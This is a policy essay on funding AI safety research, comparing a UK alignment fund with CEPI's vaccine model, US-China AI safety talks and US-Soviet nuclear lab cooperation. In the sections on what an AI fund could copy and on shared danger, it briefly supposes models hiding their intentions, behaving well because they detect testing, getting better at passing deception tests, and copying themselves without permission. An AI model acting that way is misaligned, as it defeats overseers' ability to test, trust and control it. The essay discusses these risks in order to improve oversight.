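Companies are contributing more to government-backed AI research, mostly in kind. The British government is providing £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab it announced in October 2026. OpenAI has promised the lab £100 million in compute and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Such contributions cost the giver less than their face value, and researchers can spend them only on the giver's products. A lab that builds its methods around two companies' models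 will find it hard to do without them later. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) had already linked the February contributions to the Alignment Project to questions about digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on.

Irving once thought that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside the companies, because they had the models and the compute, but after two years in government he called that view "a bad take". He wrote that safety teams at the companies tend to choose from a narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. Resolution stayed independent for this reason and because its founders might need to say publicly that alignment is failing ("We might need to yell"), which they expect to be easier if they do not work for a developer.

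Even Resolution is not fully independent. It will need access to the companies' best models, and it expects the next wave of philanthropy to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who became rich when Anthropic went public. A donor who holds Anthropic shares has less control over a grantee than Anthropic would, but still loses money if the grantee's findings frighten investors.

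## CEPI, a pooled fund for vaccine research

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) pays companies and universities to develop vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics but offer little prospect of profit. It was founded by Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum, and launched at Davos in January 2017. Like the Alignment Project, it collects money from governments and philanthropists and passes it to outside researchers. Unlike that fund, it has its own permanent organisation, and its contracts set conditions on who gets the results and at what price.

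### Why the vaccines did not exist

Researchers at Canada's public health agency invented an Ebola vaccine in 2003, and by 2005 it had shown very promising results in animals. A biotechnology company licensed it in 2010, but nobody tested it in healthy people until 2014, when an epidemic that would kill 11,310 people was already under way in West Africa. If the early safety trials had already taken place, researchers could probably have tested the vaccine's effectiveness up to six months sooner, according to *R&D for Emerging Infectious Diseases of Epidemic Potential* (Gopinathan, Peacocke and colleagues, 2020).

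Companies had good commercial reasons not to develop such vaccines. Developing a vaccine takes more than ten years on average and costs perhaps $200 million to $500 million, and a candidate not yet in human trials has less than a 10% chance of reaching the market. To recover that money, a company needs large and predictable sales. Ebola outbreaks were rare, and before 2014 most of the recent ones had been in rural areas of Uganda or the Democratic Republic of the Congo, so a vaccine would mostly have sat in a stockpile. Companies also cannot show that a vaccine works unless people are catching the disease. Trials of Ebola vaccines in Liberia and Sierra Leone did not clearly show whether the vaccines worked, because the epidemic was already fading.

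Individual governments neglected these vaccines too, partly because of free riding, but also because the benefits were remote and uncertain and health ministries faced diseases that killed more people every year. The world as a whole still lost by this neglect. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* puts the economic and social cost of the West African epidemic at more than $53 billion, which would pay for about a hundred vaccines at $500 million each. But no one country bore that cost, so none had enough reason to pay for prevention on its own. In its founding concept note, CEPI (2016) offered governments a "joint global insurance policy" instead.

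### Pledges and the portfolio

Donors pledge money for several years at a time. By March 2019, CEPI had raised $750 million of its $1 billion target from Norway, Germany, Japan, Canada, Australia and the two foundations (Ravelo, *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens*, 2019). By December 2019, it had committed up to $706 million to vaccine development (Huneycutt, Lurie and colleagues, *Finding equipoise*, 2020).

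Raising more has been difficult, even after a pandemic. In March 2022 CEPI asked for $3.5 billion and got just over $1.5 billion (Ravelo, 2022, *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment*). It estimates that it needs $3.6 billion for 2027–2031 and had secured $1.1 billion of that by February 2026, according to Devex. In September 2026 it announced $106 million from Norway, up to $134 million from Britain and a promise from Ethiopia to keep contributing (CEPI, 2026). More than 30 national governments now back the fund. Britain's pledge is nearly four times the total that all backers put into the Alignment Project.

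A secretariat manages the money as a portfolio, and a scientific committee advises it on which diseases and projects to choose. In December 2019 the portfolio had 19 vaccine candidates against five diseases: Lassa fever, MERS, Nipah, chikungunya and Rift Valley fever. CEPI was also paying for three platforms, which are general methods that researchers can quickly adapt to a new disease.

CEPI funds so many candidates because most will fail. If each has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 19 succeeds is about 86% (1 − 0.9¹⁹). But 19 candidates for five diseases is only about four each, which gives a 34% chance of a vaccine for any particular disease. The real odds were better for candidates that had already passed some tests. The odds are worse if several candidates share a weakness, so it helps to choose different technologies.

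CEPI did this in 2026 during an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus behind the West African epidemic. By August it was backing five candidates built on different technologies, according to its *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026), though the fifth had yet to begin human trials. By 13 September the outbreak had killed more than 3,500 people and there was still no licensed vaccine, as CEPI reported in *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). A standing fund helps most with the threats its advisers chose years earlier, and Bundibugyo was not among the five diseases in CEPI's 2019 portfolio.

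### What the contracts require

CEPI pays developers in stages. The contract sets benchmarks, such as completing a safety trial, that the developer must reach to get the next payment. CEPI can therefore stop funding a weak vaccine candidate before the most expensive trials. A joint committee of CEPI and the developer monitors the work.

The access terms vary from one contract to another. Those for Covid-19 vaccines included several of the following, as Halabi, Gostin and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships*:

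- **First refusal:** the developer must offer doses from the CEPI-funded part of its production to an international buying scheme before anyone else.
- **Price:** the developer charges the cost of production plus an agreed percentage, or charges poorer countries less than richer ones.
- **Public health licence:** if the developer does not keep its commitments, CEPI can give the project to somebody else.

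CEPI also requires developers to disclose clinical data and all results promptly, including negative ones.

### Twelve days in January 2020

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. By 23 January, when the world had 581 confirmed cases, CEPI had started its first three vaccine programmes. It could move quickly because it already had money, staff and framework agreements with some developers, including CureVac and the University of Queensland. With other developers, CEPI signed short contracts that released some money at once and left most of the access terms for a second, larger contract. Novavax signed its first on 20 March and its second on 11 May, according to an external review that CEPI commissioned from Georgetown University (CEPI, 2022).

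Within five months CEPI had the world's largest portfolio of Covid-19 vaccine candidates. Three of them, from Oxford and AstraZeneca, Moderna, and Novavax, became widely known vaccines, but CEPI's money mattered much more for some than for others.

CEPI gave Moderna nearly $1 million in January 2020. That may have saved some time at the start, but it was a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a vaccine, and Moderna would very likely have succeeded without it. Novavax received far more, up to $399 million, and CEPI was one of its first investors. This money was probably important, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did not list the vaccine for emergency use until December 2021, when eight other vaccines already made up the vast majority of doses delivered worldwide.

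The Oxford vaccine is CEPI's best result, and it owes much to funding CEPI provided before the pandemic. CEPI had paid Oxford to work on a vaccine against MERS, a disease caused by a related virus, and the researchers adapted the same platform to Covid-19. By January 2022 AstraZeneca and its partners had supplied 2.5 billion doses, about two thirds of them to low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Halabi and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccine saved 6 million lives in its first year.

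AstraZeneca also promised to sell the vaccine at no profit during the pandemic. Oxford had pressed for this, and Oxford's contract with CEPI influenced its agreement with the company. CEPI had the right to audit AstraZeneca's no-profit calculation. This seems to be the clearest case of an access condition in a research contract affecting what happened to the product. However, the evidence comes mostly from CEPI's side, because Halabi and colleagues based their article on the external review, for which they interviewed CEPI personnel but none of the companies.

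### Where the doses went

CEPI, WHO, UNICEF and Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, set up a scheme called COVAX to buy and distribute Covid-19 vaccines. Rich countries were supposed to buy through COVAX alongside 92 poorer ones, so that all shared the risk that any one vaccine might fail. COVAX aimed to distribute 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It had shipped about 1.1 billion by mid-January 2022 and had still not reached 2 billion that September. Nearly 85% of the doses people received went to high-income and upper-middle-income countries.

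The main reason was that rich governments bought directly from the manufacturers. The United States alone had contracts for more than 1 billion doses by March 2021, all for its own population. Some producing countries also restricted exports. CEPI's right of first refusal did little to prevent this, because it covered only the production that CEPI had helped to fund. Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi preferred deals with rich governments, which offered better returns and fewer conditions. The Georgetown reviewers found that CEPI got its best access terms from universities and from smaller, newer companies.

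Of the 2 billion doses of the Oxford vaccine supplied worldwide by November 2021, roughly 1.3 billion had gone to poorer countries. COVAX had delivered more than 175 million doses, so most of the poorer countries' supply must have arrived by other routes. At least for this vaccine, a low price and a producer willing to supply poorer countries evidently did more for access than the central buying scheme.

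### The dispute over the access policy

CEPI's access policy was controversial long before Covid-19. The board approved the first version in February 2017 for a one-year trial. Legal experts from WHO, the Wellcome Trust and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) had helped write it. The policy set out what CEPI expected from developers on prices and intellectual property. It also required CEPI to publish a summary of each contract's main terms, unless the board agreed there was an exceptional reason not to.

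Companies objected, and in December 2018 the board replaced the policy with a two-page statement of principles. The new text left out most of the detail on prices and intellectual property. It required the secretariat to summarise contracts for the board but did not commit CEPI to publishing the summaries. Only seven voting members attended the meeting. CEPI said that three had been unable to come and that it had sent the draft to every member beforehand.

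MSF had sat on the board for its first two years. In its *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019), MSF called the new policy "vague, toothless and weak" and said the policy no longer guaranteed an affordable price. It complained that the board had never properly used the original policy when signing contracts. It wanted enforceable commitments on price and a review of the contracts by independent experts.

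CEPI replied that the old rules had been "a barrier to many potential partners". It said it would write access into legally binding contracts, on terms suited to each developer, and by the end of the month would publish an account of how it was doing this. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *exchange of letters between MSF and CEPI* (2019) reproduces the reply. The board kept the new policy. CEPI later set up a committee to review access terms in all funding agreements. By March 2020 MSF was "cautiously optimistic", but the committee was less satisfied. In January 2020 its members had asked CEPI to explain how it would apply the policy "in a way that has teeth", according to Public Citizen's *Covax's Choices* (2020).

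It is hard to tell who was right, because CEPI never fully tried the strict policy. Softer terms did not bring in most of the largest companies in 2020. The universities and small companies that did sign had fewer alternatives, and some might have accepted stricter rules. But CEPI has obtained specific commitments under the softer policy. In 2023 American regulators licensed the first chikungunya vaccine, which CEPI had supported. In a review for CEPI (2025), Georgetown found useful terms in four chikungunya contracts, including emergency stocks that the manufacturer keeps replenishing and a CEPI share of revenue from rich countries.

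The same review found weaknesses in CEPI's contracts. They defined an outbreak in different ways, and one appeared to let the developer seek a court order when CEPI used its public health licence, which could delay the handover in the middle of an epidemic. Georgetown had already advised CEPI in 2022 to check how its contracts handled disputes.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. MSF and other groups asked CEPI for more openness in December 2023, and its chief executive, Richard Hatchett, replied that CEPI's partners do not allow it to publish full contracts. He said that CEPI gives its board and donors detailed summaries and has taken legal action when a developer threatened not to comply, and he argued that confidentiality gets it better terms (Public Citizen, 2024, *CEPI Response to Letter Urging Greater Transparency*). That argument may be correct, but only people who have seen the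 contracts can judge it.

### What an AI safety fund could copy

CEPI's standing funding would transfer well to AI safety research, and the Alignment Project lacked it. An AI fund with permanent staff, reserved compute and framework agreements with several research teams could start work within weeks if a new model showed unexpected dangerous behaviour. However, the fund would need some way to keep emergencies from displacing its planned research. CEPI's work on its original diseases slowed in 2020 because of Covid-19, according to the mid-term review of CEPI (2021).

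Funding a portfolio of alignment methods also makes sense, because nobody knows which ones will work on more capable models. The methods need to be different enough that they don't all fail together. If models learned to hide their intentions, for example, five projects that all rely on reading a model's written reasoning would be much less useful than five that use different methods.

An AI fund could also put sharing terms in its contracts before the research begins, when the grantee most needs the money. A duty to publish negative results would be especially useful, because a developer might otherwise rely on a safeguard that others have already found ineffective. The fund could make exceptions for findings that would help an attacker. It should expect to get the best terms from universities and small organisations, as CEPI did. The leading AI companies, like Pfizer in 2020, have plenty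 of other money, so a modest grant is unlikely to persuade them to give up control of anything valuable.

Vaccine research's test of success is the hardest part for alignment research to copy. In the Ebola trial in Guinea in 2015, researchers identified each new patient's contacts, and those people's contacts, and randomly assigned each group to get the vaccine immediately or after 21 days. None of the 5,837 people who received the vaccine fell ill ten or more days later, while 23 people without it did. Alignment research has no comparable trial. A model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested, and a method that works on one model may fail on the next.

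Milestone payments are therefore riskier in AI. A fund could pay a team for reducing how often a model deceives its testers, but the team might just make the model better at passing that test. Independent evaluators with new tests for each stage would help, though they could not promise that the improvement would last the way a vaccine's protection often does.

Countries competed for Covid-19 doses because a dose given to one person cannot protect another. AI safety techniques would be easier to share in this respect, since any number of developers can use a published technique, though they need compute and skilled staff to apply it.

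AI safety is also less commercially neglected than Ebola vaccines were, since companies already pay for safety research that improves their products. A fund modelled on CEPI would add more by paying for work that no company can easily sell, such as verification methods.

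## Safety research between the United States and China

American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so a safety technique that both countries adopted would cover most of the danger. But each government sees the other as its main rival in AI and doesn't want to help it by accident. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall of Oxford and 21 co-authors, examines which topics are safe enough to share. Two of the co-authors, Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the Singapore Consensus. None of the 22 is at a Chinese institution, and a Chinese team might have had different concerns.

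Researchers in the two countries work together a great deal. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The governments have done much less. AI was first on the agenda of a summit between their presidents in 2023, and officials held one dialogue dedicated to AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

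### Four risks and four kinds of research

Bucknall and colleagues weigh four risks. One is that safety research makes AI more capable everywhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they prefer. This can make the model safer, but it also makes it more capable. Another risk is that sharing a technique could narrow the gap between the two countries, because if the leader already uses it, only the rival's models improve.

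Joint work could also expose secrets that have little to do with AI. Researchers studying how an AI system might attack a country's computer networks may need to know how those networks are built. A partner might also cheat, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

The table sets these risks against the four areas of research that the paper compares.

| Area | Why work together | What could go wrong | Judgement |
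|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Both sides can trust a tool they built together | Inspectors learn about chips and data centres, or a partner hides a backdoor | More suitable |
| Protocols | Both sides follow the same good practice | A country steers the rules in its own favour | More suitable |
| Infrastructure | Researchers share software and compute | A partner uses them to build stronger or harmful systems | Harder |
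| Evaluations | Each side can use the other's results | Testing methods improve a rival's models | Harder |

Verification does well because it only confirms or refutes an existing claim. If a developer says it trained a model on a certain data set, the other side needs to learn only whether that is true. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft observe their territory with certified sensors whose resolution is fixed in advance.

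Even so, a country might have to reveal a lot about its chips to help design a verification mechanism that runs on them, and inspectors in a data centre would see its security systems. A country could also build a flaw into the mechanism that lets it fake compliance later. The paper suggests developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. That should work for software, but chip companies are unlikely to publish their designs. Some proposed mechanisms avoid the problem because they don't depend on the details of the chip.

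Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's rules for what to test before releasing a model and which results should stop the release. Several Western developers have published such rules, and in 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Officials could compare these documents without anyone revealing secrets. The main danger is political, since states and companies often use international standards to advance their own interests. The paper cites telecommunications standards that Chinese organisations largely shaped and that China can apply to foreign companies in its market, but it treats such misuse as the exception.

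Protocols are low-risk largely because they record what people already know. Bucknall and colleagues compared the risks of cooperation and left the benefits to later research, so by "more suitable" they mostly mean that less can go wrong. Verification seems a better choice than protocols, because it would produce something new that neither country could make credible to the other alone.

Infrastructure ranges from testing software to data centres. Testing software is fairly harmless, and the British and Singaporean institutes already share theirs. Compute is much harder to share because a partner can use it for almost anything. The paper argues that a shared cluster would make secret advances easier to notice, since all the partners could see what was running on it. Such a cluster is unrealistic for now. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict even the computing power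 that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Cooperating on evaluations carries risks, even though evaluations measure a model without changing it. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives a developer who wants that ability a way to track progress, and a joint test may require access to the model itself. The paper therefore suggests less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content, but rivals have more reason to cooperate on the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons.

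### Counting compute and eliciting abilities

Measuring the compute used in a training run is one example of a technique that is safe to share. Suppose two countries agree to declare every run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, can do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in total and would reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, the chips should have finished it in about three days. A trustworthy record showing that they spent a month on that run would prove the declaration false.

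The inspector needs to know how many chips the training run used, how fast they ran and for how long. This information is sensitive, but it doesn't include the training data, the training method or the finished model, so the rival learns nothing about how to build a better model. The mechanism could reveal even less by reporting only whether the run exceeded the limit.

Preventing cheating is the hard part, because a developer might tamper with the chips or move part of the run to an undeclared site. Bucknall and colleagues therefore want mechanisms that resist physical tampering, backed by other checks such as inspecting particular shipments of chips.

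Capability elicitation is the opposite case. Researchers found some years ago that adding the instruction "think step by step" made language models much better at many tasks. This helped evaluators avoid underestimating models, but it also gave developers an easy way to improve them, and some have since built the instruction into their products.

Suppose American testers find a similar trick today, and a model that had solved 10 of 100 hacking tasks now solves 40. If they share the trick, a Chinese developer can have the same improvement within a day, and so can anyone in China who wants to attack a network. They could instead share only the finding that the model can solve 40 tasks when prompted well. The Chinese side would then know that its own tests might be missing something, but it would have to find the method itself and take the Americans' word for the result.

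Whether joint research is safe depends on which parts of the work the countries share, as well as on which of the paper's four areas it falls in. Two countries might share what an evaluation tests and its result but keep the method secret. For verification, they would publish the method so that everyone can trust it, but keep most of the data private.

### The September agreement

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. According to *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026), Bessent wanted the two leading AI countries to be more open with each other.

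Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account afterward. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote that the countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange to take place "by November 2026". They had also agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text is almost the same, but it refers to AI throughout instead of SI and says the next exchange will be "in November 2026".

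"Superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, but Trump uses the term for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it, though the Chinese text does not support this. The difference might matter if officials have to decide which systems the agreement covers.

Neither text includes joint research, testing, funding or named institutions. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the governments also did not explain what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what they would have to tell each other. At the same summit, the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw this working-level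 contact as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders.

### Bessent's plan and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This is the closest either government has come to proposing technical cooperation, though it was an expectation rather than an agreement. Bessent added that the countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

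He said the Shenzhen summit the following week would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

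It is unclear whether the dialogue took place. Xinhua's account of the summit has nothing about a separate session, and neither government seems to have announced one. The exchange promised for November may have been the leaders' own conversation, or officials may have met privately. There is no published result on testing methods.

The main result Bessent reported concerned military AI. He told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first promise is much broader, because it also covers the many minor decisions that armed forces make. Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark about human control. More than a week later, Udinmwen pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had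 explained how the arrangement would work.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on AI safety management, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its account should carry less weight than the official ones. It also reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

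### Talks, alerts and experiments

Bucknall and colleagues divide cooperation into coordination, where countries state shared views or pursue the same goal separately, and collaboration, where they do the work together. By these definitions, the US and Chinese governments have so far agreed only to coordinate.

| Arrangement | What each side contributes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
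| Dialogue | Its views on risks and benefits | Agreed in September, with no session announced since |
| Incident channel | A warning about a serious incident | Agreed in September, with no published rules |
| Exchange of testing practices | Descriptions of its methods | Expected by Bessent, with no published result |
| Joint research | Staff, compute and experiments | Not agreed |

Alerts can still be valuable. If criminals used a Chinese model to attack American hospitals and Washington suspected the Chinese government, a quick message from Beijing saying what it knew could prevent retaliation. The Express Tribune's *US, China to cooperate on managing AI risks* (2026) reports that Bessent described the channel as a way for either country to report incidents involving its own models. But an alert would not explain why the model's safeguards failed or how to fix them, and the other side might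 not believe it.

Some of the missing rules are a good subject for joint technical work. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that countries agree on a common definition of an AI incident and on who should receive which information about it. Existing incident databases rely on news reports, so they miss incidents that companies don't disclose. Experts from the two countries could review past incidents and decide which ones would have required an alert. This would show fairly quickly where their governments disagree, without anyone examining a secret model.

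Testing practices are less straightforward, because the paper rates protocols as easier to share and evaluations as harder. General advice on testing counts as a protocol, but the Network has already published much of it, so exchanging it would achieve little. Sharing the details of a hacking or virology test would be far more useful but also far more dangerous.

An American and a Chinese laboratory could cheaply go a step further by running the same harmless tasks on one open-weight model from each country, in English and Chinese, and comparing their scores, much as the Network did in its third exercise. Each would pay for its own staff and compute. The laboratories would learn whether they can trust each other's results, which they would need to know before attempting anything more ambitious, though the experiment would not itself make any model safer.

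Verifying a promise to keep people involved in military decisions will eventually require research too. Outsiders cannot tell whether an officer considered a target carefully or just approved the computer's recommendation. Verification methods for AI are still at an early stage, and armed forces are less likely than companies to admit foreign inspectors. Scientists at the nuclear laboratories of the United States and Russia worked together on a similar problem.

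### China's safety researchers

China has the China AI Safety and Development Association, also called the AI Safety and Development Network in English, rather than a single AI safety institute like Britain's. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, describes it as "equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes" in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025). The government supported its creation so that the many Chinese organisations concerned with AI safety could share knowledge and take part in talks abroad. The association can represent Chinese researchers at a meeting, but a foreign institute that wanted to run a joint experiment would probably still need to find a particular laboratory as its partner.

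That partner would most likely be a university. In July 2026, Concordia AI identified 28 key safety research groups in China, and 20 of them were at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The Shanghai AI Lab, which is not a university, co-authored about one in ten papers. Tsinghua is the university most visible in the scientists' dialogues, through Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang.

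Safe RLHF (2023), by Josef Dai and colleagues in Peking University's well-known alignment group, changed the usual method of training on human ratings. The researchers asked people to rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its expected harm below a limit. Separate ratings let a developer see the trade-off between the two, which a single combined rating hides. The researchers published the method, so American companies could use it without an agreement between governments. The two countries already share a lot of safety research this way. Formal cooperation would add more in areas where researchers don't publish their results.

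Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, a rise of nearly 60% in ten months. If papers appear independently, the difference of 21 has a 95% margin of error of about ±19 (1.96 × √(57 + 36)). Conference deadlines add to the uncertainty because they lead many researchers to finish papers at the same time. Output has probably grown, but counts from two months can't establish how fast. They also don't measure the quality of the papers or how many people work on safety full-time.

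Researchers outside the established institutions have much less support. Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk that independent safety researchers had "basically no money". Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but nobody has worked out how much of it, if any, went to AI safety.

It is hard for foreign funders to send money to researchers in China. Under Chinese law, a foreign non-profit must either register an office in China or run temporary projects through a Chinese partner, with the funds passing through the partner's bank account. A Western philanthropist could therefore probably support a group at a large university but would struggle to fund two researchers working on their own. The Alignment Project accepted small independent teams from any country, but a joint fund with China might not be able to do so.

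### Shared danger and mutual suspicion

Supporters of cooperation point out that a failure in one country can hurt the other. If Chinese researchers found a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying themselves without permission, Americans would be safer if Chinese developers used it, and safer still if American developers did too. China would lose little by sharing the method, provided it revealed no commercial or military secrets. Fu raised a longer-term concern in 2019, when she told Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, that if countries used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

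Some former American officials support the talks because, they argue, discussing safety gives Washington useful insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). This argument may help to persuade sceptics in Washington, but it would also worry Chinese security officials. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators believed that the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

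American opponents have their own reasons for distrust. In a memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Bessent himself said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to stay ahead. On this view, anything that speeds up Chinese developers makes Americans less safe, even if it was meant to improve safety. Trump similarly opposes slowing down, which he says would help China catch up.

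The accusation of theft is a good reason not to give a rival access to unreleased models or the systems that protect them. It is a much weaker reason not to agree on what counts as an incident, since a definition contains nothing worth stealing. Similarly, the fear of speeding up a rival applies to elicitation methods and dual-use training techniques, but hardly at all to a tool for counting compute. Opponents have a stronger argument when they say that governments can use talks to appear cooperative while they compete. A government can attend every session, learn what worries the other side and contribute nothing. Joint experiments are less vulnerable to this, because each partner soon notices if the other isn't doing its share.

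Chinese suspicions also have some basis. The latest American chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. A few days earlier, the Financial Times reported that the United States and eight partners had agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The United States and China, by contrast, have not yet agreed on any joint experiment.

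The two policies can coexist. A country can guard its chip designs and still warn a rival about a dangerous model, and clear rules about what is secret might make officials more comfortable sharing the rest. The policies are most likely to conflict over verification. If the accord covers advanced chips, as seems likely, it may stop American and Chinese engineers from jointly designing a verification mechanism for those chips. They would then have to rely on methods that require less knowledge of the hardware, such as inspecting shipments or checking a developer's records of a training run.

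## Cooperation between American and Russian nuclear laboratories

Although the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons to use against each other, their weapons scientists cooperated much more on safety than the American and Chinese governments have on AI. In 1988 they measured each other's nuclear explosions, and from 1992 they worked inside each other's laboratories. Much of the public record comes from Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997 and helped start the cooperation between laboratories. Few people know that work better, but he is partly describing his own achievement.

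### A lock for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until somebody enters the right code, so a thief or a rogue officer cannot set it off. The United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* The Americans benefited if the Soviets used them, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war that neither government wanted.

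The early locks were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing anything sensitive about their weapons. Knowing how such a lock works is also little help in opening it. With a six-digit code, someone who understands the mechanism still has only a one-in-a-million chance with each guess. The Soviets needed only the working principle, which they could adapt to their own weapons, and they would hardly have trusted an American-made lock.

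China later asked for similar help with the locks when Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited its nuclear test site in 1982 as a private citizen. Officials at the US Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted, as Hecker recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). The legal argument seems strained, since the treaty is mainly meant to keep nuclear weapons from countries that lack them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964. But the Chinese may have wanted more than the general idea, and modern locks were probably harder to explain without giving away details of the weapon.

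RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites the locks as a reason to make a competitor safer for one's own sake. It still suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation on AI and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. That is sensible for techniques that also make models more capable, but it seems too cautious for techniques like the locks, which one country can explain without helping the other build a better weapon.

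### The dispute over Soviet tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to a yield (energy released) of 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing the limit, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty, partly because some senators doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests accurately.

American analysts estimated yields from seismic waves recorded at distant stations, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens these waves, so an explosion of the same size elsewhere looks bigger. When the United States set off an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the formula gave 300 kilotons. From 1977 the US Air Force corrected for this difference at Soviet sites, but only by about half as much as the data suggested. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The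 Politics of Verification*, blame the inadequate correction for the US government's accusations of "likely" Soviet violations throughout the 1980s.

Officials said the seismic method had an uncertainty factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Analysts could have reduced the random error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. Three independent measurements would reduce the factor from 2 to about 1.5 (2^(1/√3) ≈ 1.49). They could have corrected the systematic error by measuring explosions of known yield at the Soviet sites.

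The Reagan administration wanted a method called CORRTEX instead. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a second hole, about ten metres from the nuclear device. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and instruments at the surface record how quickly it shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so analysts can work out the yield from the speed and the properties of the rock. The administration expected the result to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, at least for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock types.

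### Two explosions in 1988

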